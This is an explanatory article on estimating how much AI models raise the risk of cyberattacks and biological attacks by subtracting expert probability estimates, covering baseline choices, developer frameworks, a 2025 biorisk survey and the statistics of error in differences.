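# Estimating AI uplift by subtracting two expert probabilities of harm

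## What uplift is and how two expert probabilities are turned into it

Companies, governments and independent researchers assess the most capable AI models for the harm people might do with them, especially through cyberattacks and biological weapons. In these assessments, *uplift* means how much access to a model changes the chance or amount of harm, compared with a stated alternative, such as attackers having only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can observe uplift directly for a rare catastrophe. One way to estimate it is to ask experts how likely the harm is with the model and without it, then subtract the second probability from the first.

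*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying methods to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined the results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models now asks developers for similar "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. The paper, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on what qualifies.

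### Why assessors want the addition and not only the total

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much of the total harm depends on that decision. Criminals broke into computer networks long before language models existed, and most of the damage they do in a given year would occur whether or not one company released another model.

Leaving out the comparison can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training use language models to plan a biological attack. They concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. No group worked with the internet alone, so the experiment could not separate what the models added from what the students might have found anyway.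 Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, later randomly assigned 45 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and the plans of the groups with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants. These results concern models from 2023 and early 2024 and do not carry over to today's far stronger ones, but studies of today's models still need a comparison group.

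In the debate over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, this addition is called *marginal risk*. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the risk of deliberate misuse that open models add beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. Several of the same people had recommended this approach in an earlier policy brief, according to the conference proceedings *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The later paper turned it into a procedure in which an analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete,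 which meant that those six could not show an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong. In their own trial analyses, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws, because attackers had used tools for that for years, and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks at each stage of its procedure. Developers of closed models differ on whether to define danger relative to a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' written danger thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, refers to uplift over a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's, from April 2025, lists things a model can do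 without comparing them to anything. A list of abilities is easier to test, but as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out, a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and does not itself measure likelihood or harm.

### The two probabilities

Four quantities do most of the work. The *baseline probability*, p0, is the estimated chance of a defined harm, over a defined period, without the model. The *with-AI probability*, p1, is the estimated chance of the same harm over the same period with the model available. Their *difference*, D, measures absolute uplift in percentage points, and their *ratio*, R, measures relative uplift:

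D = p1 − p0

R = p1 / p0

In an invented example, a panel puts the yearly chance of a cyberattack that shuts down a regional power grid at 0.30% without a certain AI model and 0.36% with it. The difference, D, is 0.06 percentage points, or six in 10,000 each year. The ratio, R, is 1.2, so the model raises the risk by a fifth. If such an attack would cost $20 billion, the model adds $12 million a year in expected losses.

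Rises in probability with the same D can have very different values of R, and vice versa. A rise from 30.00% to 30.06% has the same D as the grid example, but its R is only 1.002. A rise from 0.0030% to 0.0036% has the same R as the grid example, but its D is one hundredth the size. A headline that a model "raises the risk by 20%" is therefore not enough to tell whether the increase is worrying.

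### Where AI enters the risk equation

An expert can judge the whole catastrophe at once, or a modeller can split it into parts that are easier to judge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of splitting it that their organisation, SaferAI, has used for nine models of cyberattack:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

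AI can change every term. It may lead people who previously lacked the skill to try, let each attacker launch more attempts, help an attempt get past a defence that used to stop it, or increase the damage from a successful attack, for instance by raising the ransom a criminal can extract. Anterola and colleagues combine actors and attempts into a single volume of attacks. For each type of attack, they subtract the product without AI from the product with AI, then add up the differences.

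The chance of success usually needs splitting again, because an attack is a chain of steps that must all work. In the grid example, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into the operator's network, then a 10% chance of reaching the control system, then a 3% chance of causing a lasting shutdown. Multiplying these gives a 0.03% chance of success per attempt. (Where either of two routes will do, such as a deceptive email or a software flaw, the modeller multiplies the chances that each route fails and subtracts the result from one.) If 20 actors each try once every two years, the baseline is 0.0030 successes a year. For an event this rare, that is practically the same as the chance of at least one success in a year, 0.2996%.

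The with-AI figure of 0.36% can then arise in more than one way:

| | Without the model | Model draws in four more actors | Model raises step two from 10% to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.036% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

If both changes happen together, the result is 0.0043 successes a year, and D more than doubles, to about 0.13 points. This is plausible, since better odds could attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the link but leave it out of their calculations for simplicity.

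Neither probability measures how much harm each success causes. If a model made the blackout last a month instead of a day, p0, p1 and D would not change. To account for the extra harm, a modeller has to subtract expected harms or define the event by a minimum amount of damage.

### How the experts give their numbers

SaferAI's modellers first estimate the baseline value of each term from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. They get the with-AI values through *elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. They describe an imaginary model by the hardest task it can solve more than nine times in ten on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They then ask, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The experts answer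 for about five levels of ability per term, and a single risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 participants of varied background. Each participant first looks into the question and answers it alone. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers side by side and leads a discussion. Participants explain high and low numbers, share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they do not try to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates, usually by taking their unweighted average.

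For each quantity the participants answer four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The bounds come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Together, the answers form a *credible interval*, a range that the expert believes has a stated chance of containing the true value. If an expert's 70% confidence is justified, seven out of ten such ranges will contain the true value. Since participants choose their own confidence levels, the analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level, often 80% or 90%. Suppose an expert's best guess for step two of the grid attack is 12%, and they are 60% confident that the value is between 8% and 20%. To get a 90% credible interval, the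 analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, which gives a range of 6% to 24%.

Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question when people estimate the probability of a single event, because that probability already expresses how sure they are. Murray and colleagues keep the question for every term. That makes sense if "12%" means the share of many attempts that would succeed, since people can be more or less sure of that share. The answer is harder to interpret for a one-off catastrophe.

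Discussion can correct large errors in a group's estimates. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 76 people made forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. One group had to predict the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. A single outlying answer raised the group's first-round average to 10.16 per survey tow. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. Among participants who completed both rounds, the groups' 80% credible intervals contained the true value about 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. No group revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come simply from a second look. The revised starfish forecast was also still more than twice the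 true value. These questions were about things that monitoring teams count every year, and no comparable record exists for attacks that have never happened.

### From answers to a distribution

*Monte Carlo simulation* keeps the experts' uncertainty, which would be lost if the modeller multiplied their best guesses into a single number. The modeller turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution for each term in the risk equation. A computer then draws one random value from every distribution, calculates the risk from these values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the results show which levels of risk fit the experts' beliefs and how often each occurs in the simulation.

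The spread can also shift the central estimate. SaferAI uses a PERT distribution, whose average is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the smallest possible value, m the most likely and b the largest. With values of 6%, 12% and 24%, the average is 13%, slightly above the best guess of 12%, because the range extends further above it than below. These gaps multiply when several terms have lopsided ranges.

In each draw, Murray and colleagues take all the values from one randomly chosen expert, so that a pessimist's estimate for one step is combined with the same pessimist's estimate for the next. The variation across draws reflects uncertainty about the values but leaves out chance in whether an attack happens in a given year, and they warn that their method probably understates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. They run the simulation with baseline values to get a distribution for the risk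 without AI and with the elicited values to get one for the risk with AI, then subtract the first from the second to estimate uplift.

### The case for subtraction

The strongest reason to estimate p0 separately is that there are records from the world without the model. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber baseline on an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The lack of biological attacks in recent years is also useful evidence because it limits how common they can be. An expert asked only for "the uplift" has no such records to start from. But the records need interpretation. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, a thirtieth of the global estimate, and for biology Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

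Separate numbers also let critics show where they disagree. A reader who doubts that a model would help anyone reach a grid's control system can change 12% back to 10%, which reduces D to zero, but a claim that a model "significantly" increases risk contains no number to change. Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers check the individual probabilities. They slipped three false probabilities, each with a false rationale, into a set of twelve that they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, and the specialist objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but the result is some evidence because the specialist could have missed them. Forecasts in this form can also be checked against events. If one predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, something in it needs revision.

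D is also more useful than R to a regulator who sets a limit on risk, because it can be compared directly with that limit. The US aviation authority requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could likewise compare modelled risk with a limit fixed in advance. If society would accept one extra chance in 10,000 a year of losing a power grid, the invented model exceeds the limit because it adds six. Knowing only that R is 1.2 would not show whether the model exceeded it. Differences in expected harm can also be added across types of attack, while ratios cannot. D matches existing law less closely. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but Anterola and colleagues caution that the Californian trigger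 concerns a single incident, while their baseline is a yearly total.

All of these advantages depend on D being more than noise. Suppose that the panel's 90% credible interval for p0 in the grid example runs from 0.1% to 0.9%, a factor of three either way. That interval is 0.8 points wide, about thirteen times the D of 0.06 points. If the true baseline were 0.36% and the panel were right about p1, the uplift would be zero. A D this small is hard to trust when both probabilities are this uncertain.

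## What the two probabilities are conditional on

Experts can disagree about uplift because they have different scenarios in mind, however well they judge probabilities. "Without the model" can describe several different worlds, so two experts who agree on every fact about attackers and defences can still give different values of p0. The with-AI probability also depends on what an expert assumes about who can use the model, what safeguards it has and what else has changed by then.

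### Four meanings of "without the model"

A *no-AI baseline* is the risk in a world without generative AI. Assessors usually define it by a date, such as 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Strictly, neither attackers nor defenders have generative AI in this baseline, though many assessors consider only the attacker's tools.

Under an *internet-only baseline*, the attacker has no access to language models, but the rest of the present-day world is unchanged. Experimenters favour this baseline because they can deny volunteers a chatbot but cannot remove AI from the rest of the world. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, describe a 2025 trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and others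 with the internet and several language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes the same comparison for biology tasks on a computer. Developers also use this baseline. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those testing whether AI helps people with virology more than existing tools such as the internet do.

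Under a *current-models baseline*, the attacker can use every model already on the market. A *one-release baseline* is the same world without a single release, followed through the whole forecast period. The two can give different probabilities because other people react. If a company holds its model back, a rival may release a similar one three months later, and attackers will use that instead. The release then adds less risk than the current-models baseline suggests. But the rival may also slow down because it is under less pressure, in which case the release adds more risk than that baseline suggests.

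In the invented power-grid example, the yearly risk with the new model was 0.36%. Suppose that everyone accepts that figure, and also accepts the following (equally invented) values for the four baselines:

| Baseline | p0 | D, in percentage points | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (tools of 2021) | 0.12% | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| Internet only | 0.15% | 0.21 | 2.4 |
| Current models | 0.30% | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| One release | 0.34% | 0.02 | 1.06 |

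The company could truthfully announce that its model triples the risk or that it raises the risk by 6%. The largest D is twelve times the smallest, even though no expert has made an error. The order of the rows could also be different. If defenders now use AI to find and repair software flaws, an attacker who has only a search engine may do worse today than in 2021, which would put the internet-only figure below the no-AI one.

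Only the one-release baseline measures how the company's decision changes the probability of harm. A legislature may instead want to know how AI as a whole has changed it, which the no-AI baseline measures.

A no-AI baseline for cyberattacks no longer describes current conditions. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency saw no new methods.

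This weakens the case for estimating p0 separately from records, since records of a world without AI-assisted attacks become scarcer as such attacks become common. An analyst who wants the no-AI risk for 2027 has to imagine how crime and defence would have developed without AI, and cannot check the answer against incident reports. Using the old figures unchanged is worse, because the difference between the two probabilities then includes the effects of everything else that has changed since the figures were collected, such as new ransom tactics or better backups. Analysts can still use recent incident reports to support a current-models baseline.

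### The baselines in company frameworks

The large developers' policies mix these baselines, sometimes within one document. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards making known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The framework covers a danger only if the harm is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not bring it about at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example baseline for this test too. For AI that speeds up AI research, however, OpenAI uses its own researchers in 2024 as the baseline.

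OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the 2021 comparison for the middle of its three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Its lowest tier covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The same model can fit both descriptions. A new model might add little to what people can get from free AI models, which are arguably public information, and still be far more help than anything available in 2021. OpenAI says that in doubtful cases it treats a model as having crossed any threshold it cannot rule out, which would put this one in the middle tier.

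Anthropic chose a later date than OpenAI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, sets a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Those include GPT-4, so some of the help that counts as uplift under OpenAI's date would not count under Anthropic's. For existing weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and names no comparison. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its comparison, which is closer to OpenAI's practice.

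These dates apply to judging whether a model is dangerous. When OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to do about a dangerous model, both take into account models that other developers have already released, which is a current-models baseline. OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' deployments when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

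Anthropic uses the term *marginal risk analysis* for the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This comparison is narrower than the one used for the marginal risk of open models, which also includes older technology. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the total is limited. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

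Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it at the same time.

### How small steps add up

Suppose ten models come out one after another, each raising the yearly risk by 10% over the one before. The risk multiplies by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a risk that began at 0.30% ends at 0.78%. If the rule is to stop at a 20% increase, and each company compares its model only with those already on the market, no company stops, even though the risk has more than doubled from its starting level by the eighth release. Several developers releasing several models a year could reach eight releases quickly.

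A one-release baseline can miss an increase in risk even when it happens in a single jump. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and the risk is 0.30% if none is available and 0.78% if at least one is. If any single model were removed, attackers would switch to another, so each developer can correctly report an uplift of zero even though the five together have added 0.48 percentage points.

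Adding uplifts can also overestimate the total. If an attacker needs two different AI tools, one for designing a pathogen and one for laboratory advice, then removing either prevents the attack. Each tool's uplift is the full 0.48 points, so adding the two figures counts the same harm twice. A regulator therefore cannot generally find the effect of AI as a whole by adding up one-release uplifts from each company.

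Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 avoids these problems, but each year it makes p0 more hypothetical and the comparison less relevant to the decision at hand. By 2026, a mediocre new model may show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 without changing what an attacker can do. A regulator with a limit on total risk can compare that limit directly with p1, which does not depend on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk fits that approach. The one-release D is still useful for deciding whether blocking a particular model would reduce the total risk.

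### The 2025 biorisk survey

The choice of comparison also matters when the two probabilities come from a survey. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments). Between December 2024 and February 2025, participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do, and under others that added safeguards.

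The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey reports these medians for the experts:

| What the experts were to assume | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza ability, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

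The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions ask for help with experiments that have gone wrong. The safeguards in the last row are measures against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The superforecasters' results for the AI scenarios were similar to the experts'.

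Most of the experts (59%) reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The organisers invited about 1,500 experts, but only around 3% took part. They told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and people willing to spend that long on the subject may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

The summary's error bars show a 95% confidence interval for the median, which indicates how precisely the sample estimates the median, not how much participants agreed. With enough participants, the interval would be narrow even if individuals disagreed widely. A later survey by the same group asked 77 people a nearly identical question. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

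Most of the 2025 participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the researchers, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, and today's models are far stronger. The natural inferences, that the experts' forecast for 2028 is now 1.5% and that AI has added 1.2 points, both need more care.

### What an unconditional forecast already contains

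The 0.3% is an unconditional forecast, made without assuming anything about the test, so it averages over the futures that an expert thinks possible, including some in which AI passes. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls it the "baseline annual risk", which makes it easy to mistake for p0, the forecast for a world without the capability.

If q is the chance that an expert gives to the capability arriving, the expert's answers should satisfy

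p(unconditional) = q × p(with) + (1 − q) × p(without)

Solving for the missing term gives

p(without) = [p(unconditional) − q × p(with)] / (1 − q)

Take one expert whose answers are 0.3% and 1.5%. If this expert gave the capability a 10% chance, the futures in which it arrives account for 0.15 points of the 0.3%. The other 0.15 points have to come from the remaining 90% of futures, so the risk without the capability is 0.15 / 0.9, or about 0.17%. At q = 20% the futures with the capability account for the whole 0.3%, and nothing is left:

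| Chance of the capability, q | p(without) | D, in percentage points | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 1.20 | 5 |
| 5% | 0.24% | 1.26 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.33 | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 1.41 | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.50 | no finite value |

If q were above 20%, p(without) would have to be negative, so the expert's answers would contradict each other. For q between 0 and 20%, D ranges only from 1.2 to 1.5 points, while R can take any value from 5 upwards. D varies so little because subtracting the unconditional forecast from p(with) gives exactly (1 − q) × D. When an expert thinks a capability is unlikely, using the unconditional forecast in place of p(without) therefore barely changes the difference, but it can badly understate the ratio.

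The participants' expected dates suggest that many gave the capability a low q. The scenarios concerned test results in the first quarter of 2026, and someone who expects a result after 2030 will usually give it a small chance of arriving that early. The epidemic question was about 2028, so "without" in the equation means no such result by early 2026, which still leaves two years or more for the capability to arrive before or during the forecast year. Anyone who believes the capability is dangerous would estimate an even lower risk for a 2028 in which it had never arrived.

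Once a capability has arrived and forecasters know it, q is 100% and the unconditional forecast becomes the with-AI forecast. Parry and colleagues also call the later survey's 0.3% a baseline, but they collected it after o3 had matched the virologists. In terms of the test result, it corresponds to the earlier survey's 1.5%, not its 0.3%. The word "baseline" is therefore a poor guide to which side of the subtraction a number belongs on. The comparison does not show that anyone changed their view, because the panels differed and some respondents may not have known about o3 or had it in mind.

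The equation holds for one coherent person and need not hold for the medians of a group. Here are three invented experts, each of whose answers satisfy it:

| | q | With | Without | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.30% |
| Expert B | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| Expert C | 40% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 2.60% |
| Median | 40% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.30% |

The median unconditional and with-AI forecasts are the same 0.3% and 1.5% as in the survey. Putting the median q of 40% into the equation gives a risk without the capability of minus 0.5%, which is impossible, even though all three experts are consistent and their actual median for that risk is 0.2%. This happens because the medians come from different people, with the 0.3% from A, the 1.5% from B and the 40% from C. Neither a negative nor a sensible-looking result from published medians therefore proves whether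 the experts contradicted themselves. A survey can avoid the problem by asking each participant for q, or for p(without) directly, and doing the arithmetic person by person before taking any median.

### News of a capability and the effect of a release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would *cause* the risk to change. Even a correct p(without) doesn't provide this, because the experts estimated the risk *given* that AI passes a test. Passing the test is also evidence that AI is progressing quickly, that other developers will soon have similar models, and perhaps that virology is easier to learn than people thought. All of this can raise a forecast even if the tested model helps no one.

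A hypothetical case shows how much the two quantities can differ. A panel thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress worldwide is fast. If it is fast, strong models are widespread and the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 1.0%; if it is slow, the risk is 0.1%. One company is about to test an unreleased model, which has an 80% chance of passing if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow.

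The overall chance of a pass is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%. Most passes happen in the fast world, so after a pass the panel should raise its probability of fast progress from 20% to 80%. Its forecast of an epidemic then becomes 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.82%. After a fail, the probability of fast progress drops to 5% and the forecast to 0.145%. The two forecasts differ by 0.675 points even though the company has not released anything.

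Suppose that releasing the model would add 0.05 percentage points in either world. An analyst who subtracts the forecast for "fails" from the forecast for "passes and goes on sale" gets 0.87% − 0.145% = 0.725 points, more than fourteen times what the release adds. If the company withheld the model, the risk would fall only from 0.87% to 0.82%, because the other developers' models would still be there.

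News can also make a capability look less dangerous than it is. Governments might respond to an alarming test result by requiring DNA companies to screen their orders, and an expert who expects this will give a lower forecast. Suppose an expert who answered 1.25% in the survey's influenza scenario saw a 30% chance that the safeguards would be in place, and would put the risk at 0.4% if they were. By the same equation as before, the expert's estimate of the risk without safeguards is (1.25% − 0.3 × 0.4%) / 0.7, or about 1.6%.

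The 0.4% estimate assumes safeguards that include DNA screening, but the 0.3% estimate does not assume screening. Screening would also stop some attackers who use no AI, so subtracting 0.3% from 0.4% understates the risk that AI adds when safeguards are in place. A fair p0 would be the risk with screening and without the influenza ability. If that were 0.2%, the ability would add 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.1.

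A risk model can reduce these problems by changing only the quantities that AI is assumed to affect. In Righetti's model of epidemics started by lone attackers, AI raises the share of people able to make a virus and the share who would try. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic is about 20% with or without AI, and the likely death toll is also the same. The result depends on whether those are the right quantities to hold constant, but readers can see the choice and dispute it.

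In a survey, the wording of the question has to isolate the effect of the release. For the epidemic example, the question would first tell every expert the model's test results, so that both answers rest on the same information about the model. It would then describe two futures. In one, the company releases the model on a stated date with stated safeguards. In the other, it keeps the model internal throughout the forecast period because of a contract dispute unrelated to safety. The question specifies this reason because an expert who hears only that a company held back a model may infer that the company found something alarming. Other developers and governments would be free to react in both futures, since their reactions are part of what the release causes.

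## How errors in two estimates carry over to their difference

Even when a question is worded well enough that every expert knows what the two probabilities mean, their estimates will contain some error. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes most of what they have in common but can leave both errors in the result. An error that is small relative to either probability can therefore be several times larger than the difference between them.

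### The variance of D

Each estimate is the true value plus an error:

estimated p0 = p0 + e0

estimated p1 = p1 + e1

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

estimated D = D + (e1 − e0)

If the model adds no risk, D is zero and the estimate consists entirely of the two errors. *Critique of Difference Scores* makes the same point about testing a person twice when the person hasn't changed.

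Statisticians measure the size of an error by its *variance*, which is the average of its square if the errors average zero. The square of e1 − e0 is e1² + e0² − 2e1e0, and averaging each term gives

Var(estimated D) = Var(e0) + Var(e1) − 2 Cov(e0, e1)

The *covariance*, Cov(e0, e1), is the average product of the two errors. It is positive when the estimates tend to be too high or too low together, which makes the error in D smaller. If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the variances add, even though the estimates are subtracted, because underestimating p0 inflates D just as much as overestimating p1.

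Suppose the 0.30% and 0.36% in the power-grid example are the true values, and a panel estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.2 percentage points. The variance of the estimated D is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so its standard deviation is 0.28 points, while the true D is only 0.06 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 42% of such panels would conclude that the model makes attacks less likely.

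A panel that reports a large D may be even further from the truth. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point difference had a standard error of 3.3 points and was statistically significant. But other research on births suggests that any real difference is well under one point. If it were 0.1 points, 46% of the significant results from studies of this size would have the wrong sign, and those results would exaggerate the size of the difference by a factor of 77 on average.

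By the same calculation, an estimated D in the grid example would need to be at least 0.55 points, nine times its true value, to pass the test. About 27% of the estimates that passed would have the wrong sign. If organisations publicise only the estimates that stand out, readers will see mostly exaggerated ones. Gelman and Carlin recommend using outside evidence to decide how large an effect is plausible, then judging the study's precision against that figure rather than against the study's own result. For uplift, that evidence could be how much earlier models or older hacking tools changed the rate of attacks.

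### Errors measured in factors

An error of 0.2 percentage points either way cannot be quite right for a probability of 0.30%, because about one estimate in 15 would be negative. Errors in small probabilities are easier to describe as factors. One expert may answer 3%, ten times too high, and another 0.03%, ten times too low. These two errors are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference:

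ln(estimated R) = ln R + (u1 − u0)

Here u0 and u1 are the errors in the logarithms of the two estimates. If they are independent and normal, each with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation s√2. When the true R is above 1, the estimate has the wrong sign if u1 − u0 is below −ln R. The chance of that is

P(wrong sign) = Φ(−ln R / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

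Suppose that 90% of an expert's estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, in either direction. Then s = ln 10 / 1.645 = 1.4, and s√2 is 1.98. For an R of 1.2, ln R is 0.18, and Φ(−0.18/1.98) is 46%, so the expert would do little better than a coin toss at saying whether the model raises the risk. For an R of 5 the chance of a wrong sign is 21%. The table gives the results for other values, where the error factor is the one that covers 90% of estimates:

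| True R | Error factor 1.5 | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 42% | 46% |
| 2 | 2% | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 4% | 21% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 12% |

The answers to the epidemic question varied too much for an error factor of ten to be pessimistic. In the later survey, about a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and about a quarter were at or above 1%. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, so any true value is at least 14 times away from one of them, and about a quarter or more of the respondents were wrong by at least that much. With the error factor of ten assumed above, only 10% would be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

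### What a larger panel can and cannot fix

Averaging the logarithms of n independent experts' estimates divides the variance by n, so the error in ln R has standard deviation s√(2/n). To get the sign right 95% of the time, ln R has to be 1.645 times that. If F is the error factor for one expert, solving for n gives

n = 2 × (ln F / ln R)²

If each expert's error factor F is 10, the panel needs about 320 experts for an R of 1.2, about 22 for an R of 2, and about four for an R of 5. If F is 3, an R of 1.2 still requires 73 experts. The usual IDEA panel of 10 to 20 is more than enough for a fivefold increase but far too small for a 20% increase.

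Even a panel of 320 experts could determine little more than the sign of the difference. If their combined estimate of R were 1.2, its 90% interval would run from 1.0 to 1.44, so the model's uplift could be anywhere from zero to more than twice the panel's estimate.

These figures assume that the analyst averages logarithms, but analysts usually average the probabilities themselves. An expert who is ten times too high then moves the average far more than one who is ten times too low. With F = 10 and R = 1.2, the number of experts needed rises to about 1,000. The average is also too high. Even if as many experts err upwards as downwards, a very large panel would average 2.7 times the true values, or 0.80% and 0.96% in the grid example. R would still be 1.2, but D would be 0.16 points instead of 0.06. People overestimate small probabilities in some experiments, and a paper on the *coexistence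 of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a model by Erev and colleagues in which adding random error to people's beliefs is enough to produce this overestimation.

A bias that every expert shares never averages out, whichever average the analyst uses. Each expert's error is the sum of a common part and a personal part, and a larger panel shrinks only the average of the personal parts. Suppose a model adds no risk, but every expert has read the same impressive test results and as a result puts p1 20% too high. The estimates of ten experts would be scattered widely around an R of 1.2. Ten thousand experts would put R within about 3% of 1.2, and be confidently wrong. (A bias that multiplies p0 and p1 by the same factor does drop out of R, though not out of D.)

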